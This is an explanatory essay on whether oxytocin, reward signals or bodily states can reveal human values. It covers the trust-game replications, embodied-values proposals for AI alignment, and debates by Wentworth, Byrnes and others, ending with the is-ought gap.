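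To check whether oxytocin had simply made the students bolder, the researchers ran a second experiment in which a random mechanism that copied the real trustees' behaviour decided how much came back. The gamble was the same, but nobody could betray the investor. Both groups sent 7.5 units on average. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that oxytocin specifically affects the willingness to take social risks, perhaps by helping people overcome their aversion to betrayal.

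The statistical evidence was fairly weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and found that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2.9% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts differences in the opposite direction, would give about 5.8%, just over the conventional 5% limit.

Even taken at face value, the experiment gives little support to the idea that oxytocin is a moral molecule. The trustees' decision whether to repay a stranger's trust or keep everything was the closest thing in the game to a moral choice, and oxytocin did not change how much they returned. It also did not make investors expect more back. The extra trust benefited the trustees, but investors who sent all 12 units earned slightly less on average than those who sent 4 or 8, and were more likely to get very little back.

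### What happened when others repeated it

By 2015, six more studies had combined the spray with the trust game. In *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015) pooled them with the original, for a total of 481 people. They measured each effect in standard deviations, which describe how much people ordinarily differ from one another. The oxytocin group was ahead by 0.51 standard deviations in the original experiment, but by only 0.08 across all seven studies. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled result ran from −0.12 to 0.28, so the data were compatible with a small effect or none. Nave and colleagues found this even though they had made choices that favoured oxytocin, such as leaving out games with partners whom the experimenters had described as unreliable.

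Such effects would reveal little about an individual. If the amounts sent follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.51 means that a person picked at random from the oxytocin group would be more trusting than one picked from the other group about 64% of the time. With an effect of 0.08, the figure is about 52%, compared with 50% by chance.

One of the six studies also casts doubt on the distinction between trust and boldness. Its participants played with people and with a computer that paid back at random, and oxytocin had its largest effect in the games with the computer. When Nave and colleagues reanalysed the data to account for each player's attitude to risk, the effect on trust disappeared.

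In another test of oxytocin's effect on trust, participants answered questions about their sexual habits and fantasies, then handed in their answers in an envelope they could seal and tape. Only 7% of the oxytocin group sealed and taped it, compared with 80% of the placebo group. But the experimenter knew who had received which spray and could have influenced participants without meaning to. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, repeated the study twice without letting the experimenter know who had received which spray, and found no significant effect. Their samples were large enough to rule out a large effect, though not a small one.

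*Oxytocin and Trust*, by Declerck, Boone and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment, published in 2020, that tested whether oxytocin increases trust only after some human contact. Players in the 2005 experiment had sat together at tables for a few minutes beforehand, so a defender of its result could object that the later trust games were not close copies. The researchers recruited 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some met in groups of eight before playing, and others sat in private cubicles and never met. The team, which included Ernst Fehr, the senior author of the 2005 paper, registered its predictions before collecting any data. Oxytocin did not increase trust among the men who had met. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* quotes the researchers as writing that the general hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

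Kroll, Schruers and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in a replication that Espinosa recommended after peer review. They tested 211 people, pooled the results with data from 321 of Declerck's participants, and reported no meaningful effect. They used equivalence testing, a way to test whether an effect is too small to matter. This is more informative than just failing to find an effect, because a small or noisy study can miss one that exists.

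A narrower effect has better support. In the 2020 data, oxytocin seemed to increase trust in men who had scored low on a questionnaire about their disposition to trust, when they played anonymously. Nobody had predicted this, so it could have been due to chance. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, therefore recruited only such men and predicted the effect in advance. The 359 participants sent about 15% more on oxytocin than on the placebo, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, which announced the study's journal publication in August 2026. Adding 219 low-trusting men from the earlier sample gave an increase of 16.9%, almost the same as in 2005.

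This is good evidence that the spray can have an effect. Oddly, though, the effect was no stronger in extremely distrustful men than in moderately distrustful ones. If it is equally strong throughout the low-trusting group, one would expect some of it to remain in men just above the researchers' cut-off. In any case, the finding is about distrustful men playing with strangers they never meet. Zak's argument requires that oxytocin make people in general behave better, and a recent study of generosity doesn't support that either. Dolan (2026) reports in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* that a dose increased donations in people who had experienced more adversity as children but reduced them in others.

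### Doubts about the spray and the blood test

Nobody knows how much oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the human brain. Nave and colleagues found only one human experiment in which oxytocin in spinal fluid rose after a spray, and it had three treated participants and one control. The rise appeared after 75 minutes, but most researchers test behaviour at about 45 minutes. The brain's own oxytocin might therefore increase trust even if a spray doesn't, and any increase in trust after a spray may come from the hormone acting outside the brain.

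A more basic problem with Zak's blood evidence is that the oxytocin measurements may be unreliable. Laboratories usually measure oxytocin with antibodies that bind to it, but many of these also bind to other substances in blood. Technicians have to remove those substances first, in a step called extraction. According to Nave and colleagues, skipping it can make a reading between ten and a thousand times too high, and the inflated readings may not correlate with the real ones. Zak and his co-authors skipped it, as did the researchers in a later study of 1,158 people, who found that those with very high and very low readings were more trusting than those in between. Neither result is strong evidence about oxytocin if the tests mostly measured something else.

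Christensen, Shiyanov and colleagues (2014), in *Lack of Association between Human Plasma Oxytocin and Interpersonal Trust*, added a known amount of oxytocin to blood samples and found that two common tests detected it only after extraction. Using extraction, they then measured oxytocin in twelve samples from each of 82 people, taken over about six hours while the participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They found no significant relationship between oxytocin and trust, even though some participants played with family members.

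Measurements of oxytocin in saliva have not supported the claim. *Is oxytocin a trust hormone?* reports that salivary oxytocin was associated with caution but not with general trust. The same result for oxytocin in the brain would be evidence against Zak's view, but resting levels in saliva hardly correlate even with those in blood, so it is difficult to use the finding for or against him.

### What is left of Churchland's claim

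Most of the evidence for Churchland's account comes from animals, so the account does not depend on the trust game. In animals, researchers can put oxytocin directly into the brain or disable the genes involved. Nave and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of this field, accept that oxytocin has a role in the social behaviour of other mammals. Female rats given oxytocin in the brain begin to mother pups that are not their own, and female voles given it form a preference for a particular partner. *Social bonding*, a review of this research, also links oxytocin to the attachment between mothers and their young.

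In 2023, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to breed prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and the voles still formed pair bonds. Oxytocin can therefore promote attachment without being necessary for it. This would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks a single molecule is the source of morality. It is less of a problem for Churchland, whose main claim is that moral concern developed from attachment in mammals, whatever chemicals produce that attachment.

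She has also been careful about the human evidence. She co-authored one of the papers that Nave and colleagues cite on the faults of blood tests, and another paper that suggests oxytocin might affect social behaviour indirectly, for example by reducing anxiety. Less anxious people may well be more trusting, but anxiety is not a moral value, and a drug that relieved anxiety in some other way might also increase trust.

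This leaves a plausible account of where caring came from, but it is hard to test in humans because no definite prediction follows from it about what a given amount of oxytocin will do. It also would not allow anyone to read moral values from a hormone. In animals, oxytocin is involved in a mother's aggression towards intruders as well as her tenderness towards her young, and human studies have linked it to envy, gloating and favouring one's own ethnic group. These human studies may be no more reliable than the ones on trust, but it would not be surprising if attachment had both effects, since a parent who loves her own child may be unfair to someone else's. Churchland has to rely on the other parts of her account, such as understanding the other child and learning rules that work for everyone, to say that the parent should be fair.

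### The emotions that mammals share

A related proposal replaces the single hormone with a set of brain systems. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, break human values down into three components: values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian component they use the work of Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals. He and Lucy Biven described seven emotional systems that all mammals have:

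| System | What it does |
|---|---|
| **Seeking** | Drives exploration and the search for food, shelter and other needs |
| **Rage** | Directs an animal against a specific threat |
| **Fear** | Makes an animal freeze and then, often, flee |
| **Lust** | Drives courtship and reproduction |
| **Care** | Produces tenderness, especially towards offspring |
| **Panic/grief** | Causes distress at separation from others |
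| **Play** | Helps young animals to bond and to learn skills |

Oxytocin belongs mainly to the care system, and dopamine mainly to the seeking system. These systems lie mostly in older brain regions beneath the cortex, which differ less between species than the cortex does.

Sarma and Hay want to use this list to help AI systems learn what people value. A system that infers people's values from their behaviour has to begin with some assumptions, and better assumptions would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. They imagine a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. A robot that assumed from the start that mammals form attachments would have had reason to suspect that the family might value the pet as more than food.

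The list could help with the dog, but it would be less useful with a pig. Many families love dogs and eat pigs, and Sarma and Hay admit that the line between the two is far from obvious, particularly on a farm. The care system is probably much the same in a family that keeps a pig as a pet and in one that raises pigs for bacon. The families differ in what they have learned and decided, which falls under cognition and culture.

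Sarma and Hay suspect that many apparent conflicts of value are shallower than they look. Suppose one friend wants an Indian meal and another wants an Italian one. If the first really wants spicy food and the second wants noodles, Thai food will satisfy both. Some moral disputes may be like this. In others, people share the underlying emotions but disagree about which should prevail. Two sisters may both love their father and dread losing him, yet disagree about whether he should have a risky operation. A list of shared emotions would describe the sisters accurately but would not rank those emotions. Sarma and Hay offer such a list only as a starting point, and they expect most of what people call values to come from the other two components.

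### Miller's case for the body

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that values exist outside the brain altogether. Writing in 2022 about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, he criticized researchers' usual practice of taking those values from what people say and choose. He thinks this leaves out most of the human being. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight, and people are unaware of most of what the rest does. They did not discover the immune system, for example, by introspection.

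Miller's argument starts with a thermostat, which keeps a house within a certain range of temperatures. Anyone can discover this goal by watching what the thermostat does, even though it feels nothing. The body contains thousands of similar mechanisms that keep temperature, blood sugar, blood pressure and so on within limits. Their goals come from evolution rather than from engineers. Miller concludes that the body has goals that its behaviour reveals, whether or not anyone is conscious of them. He counts these goals as revealed preferences, calls them embodied values, and wants AI systems to respect them. Biologists would have to work out an organ's goals from what it evolved to do, since the organ can't report them.

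The thermostat shows that something can have a goal, in a thin sense, without having a mind. But someone who turns the heating down at night does the thermostat no wrong, so Miller needs a further reason to think that goals of this kind are values others should respect. The term "revealed preference" makes this difference between goals and values easy to miss. In economics, it refers to what a person chose when she could have chosen something else, and a pancreas releasing insulin does not choose between alternatives.

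Without some such reason, the argument would also attribute values to cancer cells. Miller describes cancer cells as having selfish agendas, and the body's defences against cancer as expressing a preference for not dying of it. Both are products of evolution, and both act in ways that promote their own spread or survival. The obvious reason to side with the defences, as Miller does, is that the patient's life depends on them, but that is a fact about the patient's welfare, not about which cells have goals.

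Organs can also work towards things that are bad for the person. Hormones from the stomach and fat tissue are part of why people want doughnuts, though Miller attributes that desire to the brain and contrasts it with the body's interest in a long life, which favours leafy greens. When someone with obesity loses weight, these hormones shift to increase appetite, as though the old weight were the target. By the thermostat test, the body has revealed a preference for regaining the weight. A doctor who helps the patient keep it off acts against that preference for the sake of the patient's health.

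### Who decides between body and brain?

Miller accepts that the body's goals should not always take priority. He describes cases in which an AI assistant with access to medical sensors might have reason to favour the body, and others in which it might have reason to favour what the person wants. He mostly poses these cases as questions, but how he groups them shows which way he leans.

| Case | What the person wants | What the body works towards | Which Miller leans towards |
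|---|---|---|---|
| **A teenage girl with anorexia** | Not to eat today | Survival | The body |
| **A student with suicidal depression** | To die | Survival | The body |
| **A terminally ill patient in severe pain** | To die | Survival | The person |
| **A firefighter risking her life** | To save others | Survival | The person |

The body's goal is the same in every row, so it cannot explain why the verdicts differ. The student has failed some classes and lost his girlfriend. He will probably recover, and if he does, he is likely to be glad that someone stopped him. The patient has no such prospect, and may have signed an advance directive while able to think clearly. The verdicts depend on welfare, meaning how each person's life is likely to go, and on endorsed values, meaning what each would stand by on reflection.

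The firefighter's case also involves a judgement about what is right. Miller asks whether an AI system should allow a religious believer to carry out a suicide bombing. The bomber may be as sincere as the firefighter, and his heart and lungs work just as hard to keep him alive. Almost everyone would let the firefighter enter her building and stop the bomber from entering his, because she is trying to save people and he is trying to kill them, a difference that no study of their bodies would reveal.

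Miller could reply that the body's goal of survival may always count for something, even when severe pain or the lives of others count for more. This is a fair reply, and the way to test it is to find a case in which only the body's goals are left. On a ventilator, the body of someone whose brain has died can keep healing wounds and fighting infections for some time. If these goals mattered in themselves, there would be a reason to keep the ventilator running even if the person had not wanted it and no relative, unborn child or organ recipient would benefit. Miller might accept that there is such a reason, but most people would probably find it hard to see one.

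His practical advice is much easier to accept because it does not require organs to have values. He points out that a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash should take into account which injuries matter most to its passengers. A professor might want it to protect her eyes and hands, while a dancer might care more about her knees. The car would need detailed knowledge of bodies, but would use it to serve the passengers' values.

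The same is true of the girl with anorexia. A slow heartbeat and low blood pressure can show that she is in danger even if she insists that she is fine, and her doctors should believe the measurements. Miller is also right that physiology matters most when people cannot express any preference at all. An anaesthetist cannot ask a patient what she wants during an operation, so the anaesthetist monitors the patient's blood oxygen and acts when it falls, because the patient wants to wake up.

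## The view that reward signals are evidence about values which a person must interpret

Miller thinks people are unaware of most of what their bodies value. People can also be wrong about values that are more obviously their own. A woman may train for years as a lawyer and find that she dislikes the work, or realise at fifty that she pursued money mainly because her parents admired it. AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) that people learn about their own values from the brain's reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts or actions that led to it. They treat the signal as evidence about a person's values, not the values themselves, so the person has to interpret it and can get it wrong.

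### Learning about one's own values

People often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, and Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks literally. The lawyer believed she valued legal work, and experience changed her belief. A rat that presses a lever more often because food follows is also learning, but it need not have beliefs about what it values.

If people have beliefs about their values and correct them, they must have some evidence about those values. It is unclear what that evidence could be, since facts about the outside world do not seem to show anyone what to value. The role of the brain's reward signals is also puzzling, because they seem to shape what people come to want, but few people would say that they value the signals themselves. Wentworth and Lorell address both puzzles by proposing that reward signals are the evidence people have about their values.

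This crosses only part of the is-ought gap, although they describe it as a way across. A woman can infer from her reward signals that she values money, but this is still a fact about her, and it doesn't establish whether she is right to value money.

The main example is a man eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. He enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae. He pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers his opinion. Someone else tells him that they are very healthy. He already believes that he values health, so his opinion rises again, this time without any new reward signal. Finally, he reflects that he automatically recoils from putting insects in his mouth, so he would probably have felt disgusted whatever his values were. He therefore gives the disgust less weight, although he may still feel it.

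### Why the disgust counts for less

Statisticians call the last step "explaining away". A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence if a street-cleaning lorry has just gone past. It may still have rained, but the lorry would have wet the pavement anyway.

Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose that three things can cause disgust, independently of one another:

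- If the man's values oppose eating larvae, they cause disgust with probability 0.8.
- If he has a built-in aversion to insects, it causes disgust with probability 0.9.
- Other causes, such as a bad smell in the restaurant, produce disgust with probability 0.05.

Suppose also that, before he feels anything, the probability that his values oppose the dish is 0.30, whether or not he has the aversion.

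He avoids disgust only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. If his values oppose the dish and he has no aversion, for example, the probability of disgust is 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.81. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that his values oppose the dish, given that he feels disgusted:

- without the aversion, 0.30 × 0.81 ÷ (0.30 × 0.81 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87
- with the aversion, 0.30 × 0.981 ÷ (0.30 × 0.981 + 0.70 × 0.905) ≈ 0.32

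| | No built-in aversion | Built-in aversion |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of disgust if his values oppose the dish** | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| **Chance of disgust if they do not** | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| **Chance that his values oppose the dish, once he feels disgusted** | 0.87 | 0.32 |

For a man with the aversion, disgust raises the probability that his values oppose the dish only from 0.30 to 0.32. If he thinks he is as likely to have the aversion as not, disgust raises it to about 0.45. Feeling no disgust would be much stronger evidence, lowering the probability to about 0.08 with or without the aversion, because values that opposed the dish would fail to cause disgust only one time in five.

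Two diners could therefore have exactly the same disgust response, and a perfect measurement of it would still support opposite conclusions about their values.

The calculation assumes that the aversion and the man's values are unrelated, but they may well be related. Recoiling from insects since infancy might have helped lead someone to think that eating them is wrong or degrading. If 60% of people with the aversion have values that oppose the dish, his disgust raises the probability that his own values oppose it from 0.60 to about 0.62. The disgust still adds very little, but he should now conclude that his values probably oppose the dish.

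### What would make values real

If reward signals are evidence, they must be evidence of something. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a strange object that a computer program generates for a video. The object exists only in the video, but viewers can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. Similarly, readers can learn things about Harry Potter and make mistakes about him, even though nobody can meet him. Wentworth and Lorell think people see their values only through reward signals, as viewers see the object only on a screen.

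On this view, an object in a set of images counts as real to the extent that it makes the images easier to describe. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent valuation allows a shorter description of her reward signals.

Suppose a woman's brain gives a positive or negative signal after each of 1,000 meals. Recording each signal separately takes 1,000 bits, one per meal. If a rule about her tastes takes 50 bits to write down and is right about 950 of the meals, listing the 50 exceptions takes about 280 more bits, for a total of about 330. If no rule did better than guessing, the signals could not be described in many fewer than 1,000 bits, and by this test she would have no values about food.

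The test also separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Suppose that pregnancy alters the woman's tastes halfway through, and the old rule gets 200 of the last 500 meals wrong. Describing her choices with that rule and its exceptions would take about 670 bits. Adding a second rule for the later meals, as accurate as the old one was for the earlier meals, would reduce the total to about 390 bits, so the best description is that her values changed. A man may believe that he would do almost anything for power because he values it so highly, then find that he is squeamish about hurting people to get it. If he would always have been squeamish, one valuation fits his whole life, and he was wrong about what he valued. The test can give surprising results when needs vary. Salt-deprived rats that start to like intensely salty water may have changed their values or may have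 valued a steady level of salt all along, depending on which description is shorter.

Someone who knows that drugs interfere with reward signals can treat a drug rush as a fault in the evidence, just as viewers who see half of a television screen turn blue assume that the television is faulty, not that half of the object on screen has become a blue square. This is plausible for a single rush, but years of heroin use would produce a long and regular pattern of signals, and the shortest description of that pattern might well include a second valuation on which heroin is good. Wentworth later said that heroin can already overwrite people's values, which fits this test but would not reassure an addict trying to quit.

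One reader asked what would happen to a person who lost all her reward signals and had a device for programming new ones. She would probably choose the new signals based on what she remembered of her values, so the signals could no longer be her evidence for those values. A coauthor replied by comparing this to a messaging app whose main database gets wiped. Engineers can restore the database from a temporary copy, but it is still where the app normally keeps the authoritative record. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that a person's values can survive for a while without the signals. Anyone who measured only the signals during that time would miss those values.

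Wentworth and Lorell accept that human reward signals might not compress well, and that if they don't, a sceptic about values would be right. Nobody can check this yet, because checking would require a record of every reward signal over nearly a lifetime.

Even a complete record might not settle the case of the larvae. The man's disgust at insects is about as regular as anything in his reward signals, so the shortest description of those signals would surely include it. To discount it, he has to separate the regularities that are his values from those that are mere wiring, and compression provides no way to do that.

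### Wentworth's distinction between values and goodness

Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, suggests that people can find their values by imagining various things and noticing which produce a feeling of yearning, which he calls "yumminess". His own list includes a great night of dancing, certain restaurant dishes and a mathematical theory of how minds work. He thinks the strongest such feeling for many people is loving connection, which he tentatively links to oxytocin. But he warns that people who pursue only that may later find that they valued other things too.

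He contrasts values with goodness, by which he means whatever people tell one another they ought to value. Children learn from parents, teachers and books that it is good to share, obey and not pick their noses. Some of these lessons, such as rules against stealing, help everyone, while others mainly make children easier to manage. A society that condemns homosexuality may teach a gay man that his attraction is bad, but this rarely removes the attraction and often adds shame or loneliness.

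Wentworth does not advise people to do whatever appeals to them at the moment. He describes a man called Albert who throws out everything he has learned about goodness and ends up friendless, broke or in prison. Much of conventional goodness helps people get what they value in the long run, especially because doing so usually involves other people. Wentworth wants people to keep those parts because they are useful, and to drop the rest.

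Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, objected that many norms become part of what people want. A twelve-year-old girl may love crop tops and giant sweatpants because older girls wear them, and feel nothing when her parents praise kindness. Both norms come from other people, but she has internalised only the first. Wentworth agreed that the style is among her values if it appeals to her in itself. If she mainly wants the other girls to like her, being liked is the value. Noticing a pleasant feeling when she imagines the clothes is not enough to find out which it is. She could, for example, imagine wearing them where nobody would ever see her.

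### Does disowning an urge depend on another feeling?

Byrnes's deeper disagreement is about what happens when people discount a reward signal. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes (2023) argues that all wanting and judging is built from valence, which is how good or bad a thing or thought seems to a person at a given moment. A plan with positive valence tends to stay in mind and lead to action, while one with negative valence tends to give way to another thought. Valence ultimately comes from innate drives, such as those concerning pain, food and other people's approval, and people learn to attach it to whatever they associate with those drives.

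On this account, when a smoker wants to quit, the thought of a cigarette has positive valence for her, but the thought of herself as someone who craves cigarettes has negative valence. That is why she says the craving is not what she really wants. People's thoughts about themselves are especially prominent when they state their values aloud, because they are also thinking about how they will come across. Byrnes thinks this is why people's stated values can have so little influence on what they do.

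He applies this to the drug rush. Some users say that a drug has hijacked them and others say that they love it, though both groups may feel the same rush. They differ in whether the thought of themselves pursuing the drug seems good, so the judgment that the signal is faulty itself comes from valence. His other example is an allergy pill that makes someone increasingly sleepy. At first she blames the pill, but eventually she stops caring about her work and wants to go to bed, so the pill has changed what she wants, at least for the evening.

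The reply to Byrnes was that Wentworth and Lorell's account already allows for this. A person's picture of the world includes herself, so if smoking and being a smoker produce different reward signals, she will conclude that she values them differently.

That makes the two accounts compatible, but it also weakens the larvae example. The man may discount his disgust because he has correctly identified its cause, or because he likes to think of himself as an adventurous eater. Parental love can help tell these explanations apart, since it is probably at least as innate as disgust at insects. Hardly any mother who learns this concludes that her love is poor evidence that she values her children. Wentworth and Lorell could answer that she has plenty of other evidence, which remains even if one signal is explained away. But much of that evidence, such as her delight when the children come home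 from school, probably has the same innate source. It seems more likely that people discount the innate feelings they would rather not have, as Byrnes's account predicts.

Byrnes also doubts that there is a fact about their values for people to learn. "Learning" suggests that a person's beliefs are getting closer to something. In mathematics, the axioms settle which theorems follow, but reflection on values has no such fixed starting point, because a person who comes to like a new way of thinking will then use it to judge everything else. The values she reaches may depend on which thoughts she had first, or she may cycle through the same views without settling. Byrnes also expects different people to reach different values, because innate drives such as compassion and the wish for admiration vary in strength.

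Upbringing raises a similar difficulty. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell imagined growing up among children with a puritan work ethic and learning to feel good about doing his duty. If his parents had set him puzzles, he might have learned to enjoy flashes of insight instead. He would not be mistaken about his values in either case, but it would be odd to say that he had discovered values he already had.

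Wentworth and Lorell's view does not require everyone's reflection to converge, or even one person's. They say that people value many different things, and that some beliefs about values may correspond to something real while others do not. One can also apply their test to a single period of someone's life. Without convergence, however, they cannot be sure that more reflection brings a person closer to the truth about her values, since it may change them instead.

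### The sadist and the sick friend

The most troubling objection concerns people who enjoy cruelty. A reader of the larvae example imagined a sadist who feels pleasure when he hurts people but avoids hurting them because he does not endorse it. It seems natural to say that he values avoiding harm, not the pleasure. Wentworth and Lorell's approach can accommodate this case, because he may be sure that his brain produces the pleasure automatically, which would make it poor evidence that he values causing pain.

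In 2025, a critic of Wentworth's essay described a sadist who gets great pleasure from torturing animals and avoids it only because everyone has taught him that it is wrong. By Wentworth's definitions, torture is among the sadist's values, and kindness to animals is merely goodness. It seems to follow that he should be kind to animals only when this helps him torture more of them in the long run.

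Wentworth largely accepted this. He said the sadist might refrain for practical reasons, because his friends would hate what he did. But in a world where nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, he said, their own values would imply that they should do it. He thinks most people who resist this conclusion want their own values to be universally correct. He also said he would try to stop people who want to harm others.

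The answer is consistent if "values" only describes what attracts someone. But it makes reward signals useless as a guide to what is right, since the sadist's are good evidence of what he enjoys. It also fits awkwardly with the earlier answer, in which pleasure counted for little because it was automatic. Both sadists may have the same wiring. The obvious difference is that only the first disowns his pleasure, so endorsement distinguishes the two cases in a way the reward signal cannot.

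Some values have the opposite problem of bringing little pleasure. Another critic says he believes on reflection in helping sick friends, but finds it annoying to buy and deliver their groceries. Wentworth has a partial answer. He says the idea of his mathematical theory first makes him wince, because he has tried and failed to produce one, and he yearns for it only when he imagines it finished. The critic might similarly look forward to his friend's recovery. But suppose a man visits a bad-tempered aunt in a nursing home every week because he thinks he owes it to her. He dreads the visits and feels only relief when they end. If he would still stand by them after long reflection, they express an endorsed value, even if imagining them never makes him yearn for anything.

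A third critic compared a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns both. Each yearns for something that others call bad, and each hates himself for it. Most people would say the addict is right to disown his craving and the gay man is wrong to disown his attraction, but Wentworth's distinction treats the two cases alike. To tell them apart, one has to ask what each man would want to want if he understood his situation, or how well his life would go if he followed his desire.

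### Feelings, concepts and the questions people ask

Other writers disagree about whether the reward signal is even the right place to look. Gordon Seidoh Worley (2019), in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, proposes that the brain constructs values out of valence. He developed the idea in response to the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that valence represents how good or bad something is, much as vision represents its colour. Worley thinks this explains a simple thing, valence, by a more complicated one, value. In his model, many control systems in the brain each give a valence to the situation a person perceives, and the brain combines them into one number:

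overall value of situation *x* = *A*(*v*₁(*x*), *v*₂(*x*), *v*₃(*x*), …)

Each *v* is the response of one system, and *A* is whatever rule combines them. The person prefers *x* to *y* if *x* has the higher overall value. In the larvae case, disgust would be one of the inputs to the overall value, whereas for Wentworth and Lorell it is evidence that the man may reject. In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) similarly try to explain goals and values in terms of valence.

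Worley's model could make values measurable, since researchers might one day observe each system's response. But they can learn little from the model until someone specifies *A*, and his *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) acknowledges that scientists do not understand most of the layers between nerve cells and what people call values. A reader objected that people raised on an extremely powerful version of heroin would probably want it, but most people today would refuse it, even if it produced more positive valence than anything else. The refusal looks like a genuine preference. Worley replied that observing the brain in detail would require fewer assumptions than inferring values from behaviour. That may be true, but researchers would still have to decide whether to count what people want before they take the drug or afterwards.

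Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, thinks values are mainly concepts that people learn through language. Children constantly hear adults talk about concepts such as fairness and loyalty, and learn them much as they learn any others. Praise and blame then attach good or bad feelings to these concepts. Once people have enough food and shelter, strong innate rewards are rare, and people often decide what to do by asking what a good person or a good parent would do. Millidge believes this explains why a book or a conversation can change someone's values without changing their innate drives. It would also explain why people who like one idea can start to like another that is repeatedly mentioned with it.

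If Millidge is right, a reward signal could reveal that the word "loyalty" appeals to someone but not what she means by it. One woman may think loyalty requires lying for her brother, while another may think it requires persuading hers to confess. Millidge describes his account as speculative and probably wrong in many details. The account explains duties well, but a baby's attachment to its mother clearly does not depend on words, and Millidge has to treat such attachments as innate drives rather than values.

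In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that values also lie in how people divide up their options. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart and has no feelings against mixing them. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, rather than whether to have something spicy, and this affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values.

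The argument draws on reinforcement learning, a theory of how people, animals and machines learn from reward. In this theory, a reward is just a number received at a particular time. To learn from it, Masha needs a way of dividing the world into situations and actions, so that she can connect the reward to one of them. Aronowitz argues that these divisions come from language, culture and personal history as well as from her current rewards, so they do not merely reflect her values. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which fits the way French uses a new verb for each part of a movement.

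The experiment supports her claim that people's divisions have sources other than reward, but it does not show that the divisions are values. French speakers presumably do not care more than German speakers about people turning corners. Her case of Hamza bears more directly on values. Hamza always chooses whichever option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double glazing but never considers whether the glass has a visible coating, although he knows that this matters far more to birds. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he kept making such choices, but others may think he cares about birds and is bad at planning.

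One way to decide is to point out the coating and see what he does. If he changes his order at once, he probably just overlooked it. If he agrees that it matters but goes back to comparing single and double glazing, Aronowitz has a better case, and a recording of the buyer's pleasure at seeing birds would have overstated how much he cares about them.

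## The view that no bodily measurement can settle what a person values or ought to value

Wentworth and Lorell expect people to learn about their own values by interpreting reward signals. Sceptics think that no measurement of the body, however complete, could settle what a person values or ought to value. Their first argument is that facts about the body cannot establish on their own what is good or right. Their second is that a person's behaviour always fits many different sets of values, so even an observer who only wants to know what the person in fact values has to make assumptions to choose between them.

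### From low cortisol to "good"

Suppose a doctor says that a daily walk lowers cortisol, so it is good. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. The doctor has done the same. "Good" appears in her conclusion but not in her evidence, so she needs another premise:

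1. A daily walk lowers cortisol.
2. Whatever lowers cortisol is good.
3. So a daily walk is good.

A laboratory can test whether walking lowers cortisol, but not whether lowering cortisol is good. Lowering it is not always good, because people with Addison's disease make too little cortisol, and lowering it further could kill them. A doctor could say instead that lowering harmful levels of cortisol is good, but this is hard to deny only because "harmful" already means bad for the person.

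If "good" simply meant "lowers cortisol", a cortisol measurement could show that something is good without any extra premise about value. The English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for such definitions in 1903. If the two expressions meant the same thing, asking "This lowers cortisol, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" But someone who understands every word of the cortisol question can still wonder about the answer. Moore called such questions open. He thought the same would be true of any natural property, including pleasure, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

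That conclusion is too strong. In a discussion of Tyrrell_McAllister's *Sam Harris and the Is–Ought Gap* (2018), one reader pointed out that water is necessarily H₂O, but not by definition. People could understand the word "water" and still wonder what water was made of. So an open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but both may still refer to the same thing. Goodness might turn out to be some state of the body, just as water turned out to be H₂O. But chemists accepted that water is H₂O because this explained how water behaves. Low cortisol does not explain why keeping a promise is good. And if goodness were low cortisol, it would be good to have Addison's disease, which lowers cortisol.

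### Harris's appeal to wellbeing

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris bases values on wellbeing, which is a much more plausible starting point than cortisol. In his 2010 book *The Moral Landscape*, he claims that questions about values are "really questions about the wellbeing of conscious creatures" (quoted in Eurozine's *Test-tube truths*). In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, Harris (2011) summarises his argument that values depend on conscious minds, because only minds can experience wellbeing and suffering. He concludes that, since minds are part of nature, there must be right and wrong answers to questions about values, and science could in principle find them. If he is right, a signal that measured wellbeing accurately would tell us a great deal about what we ought to do.

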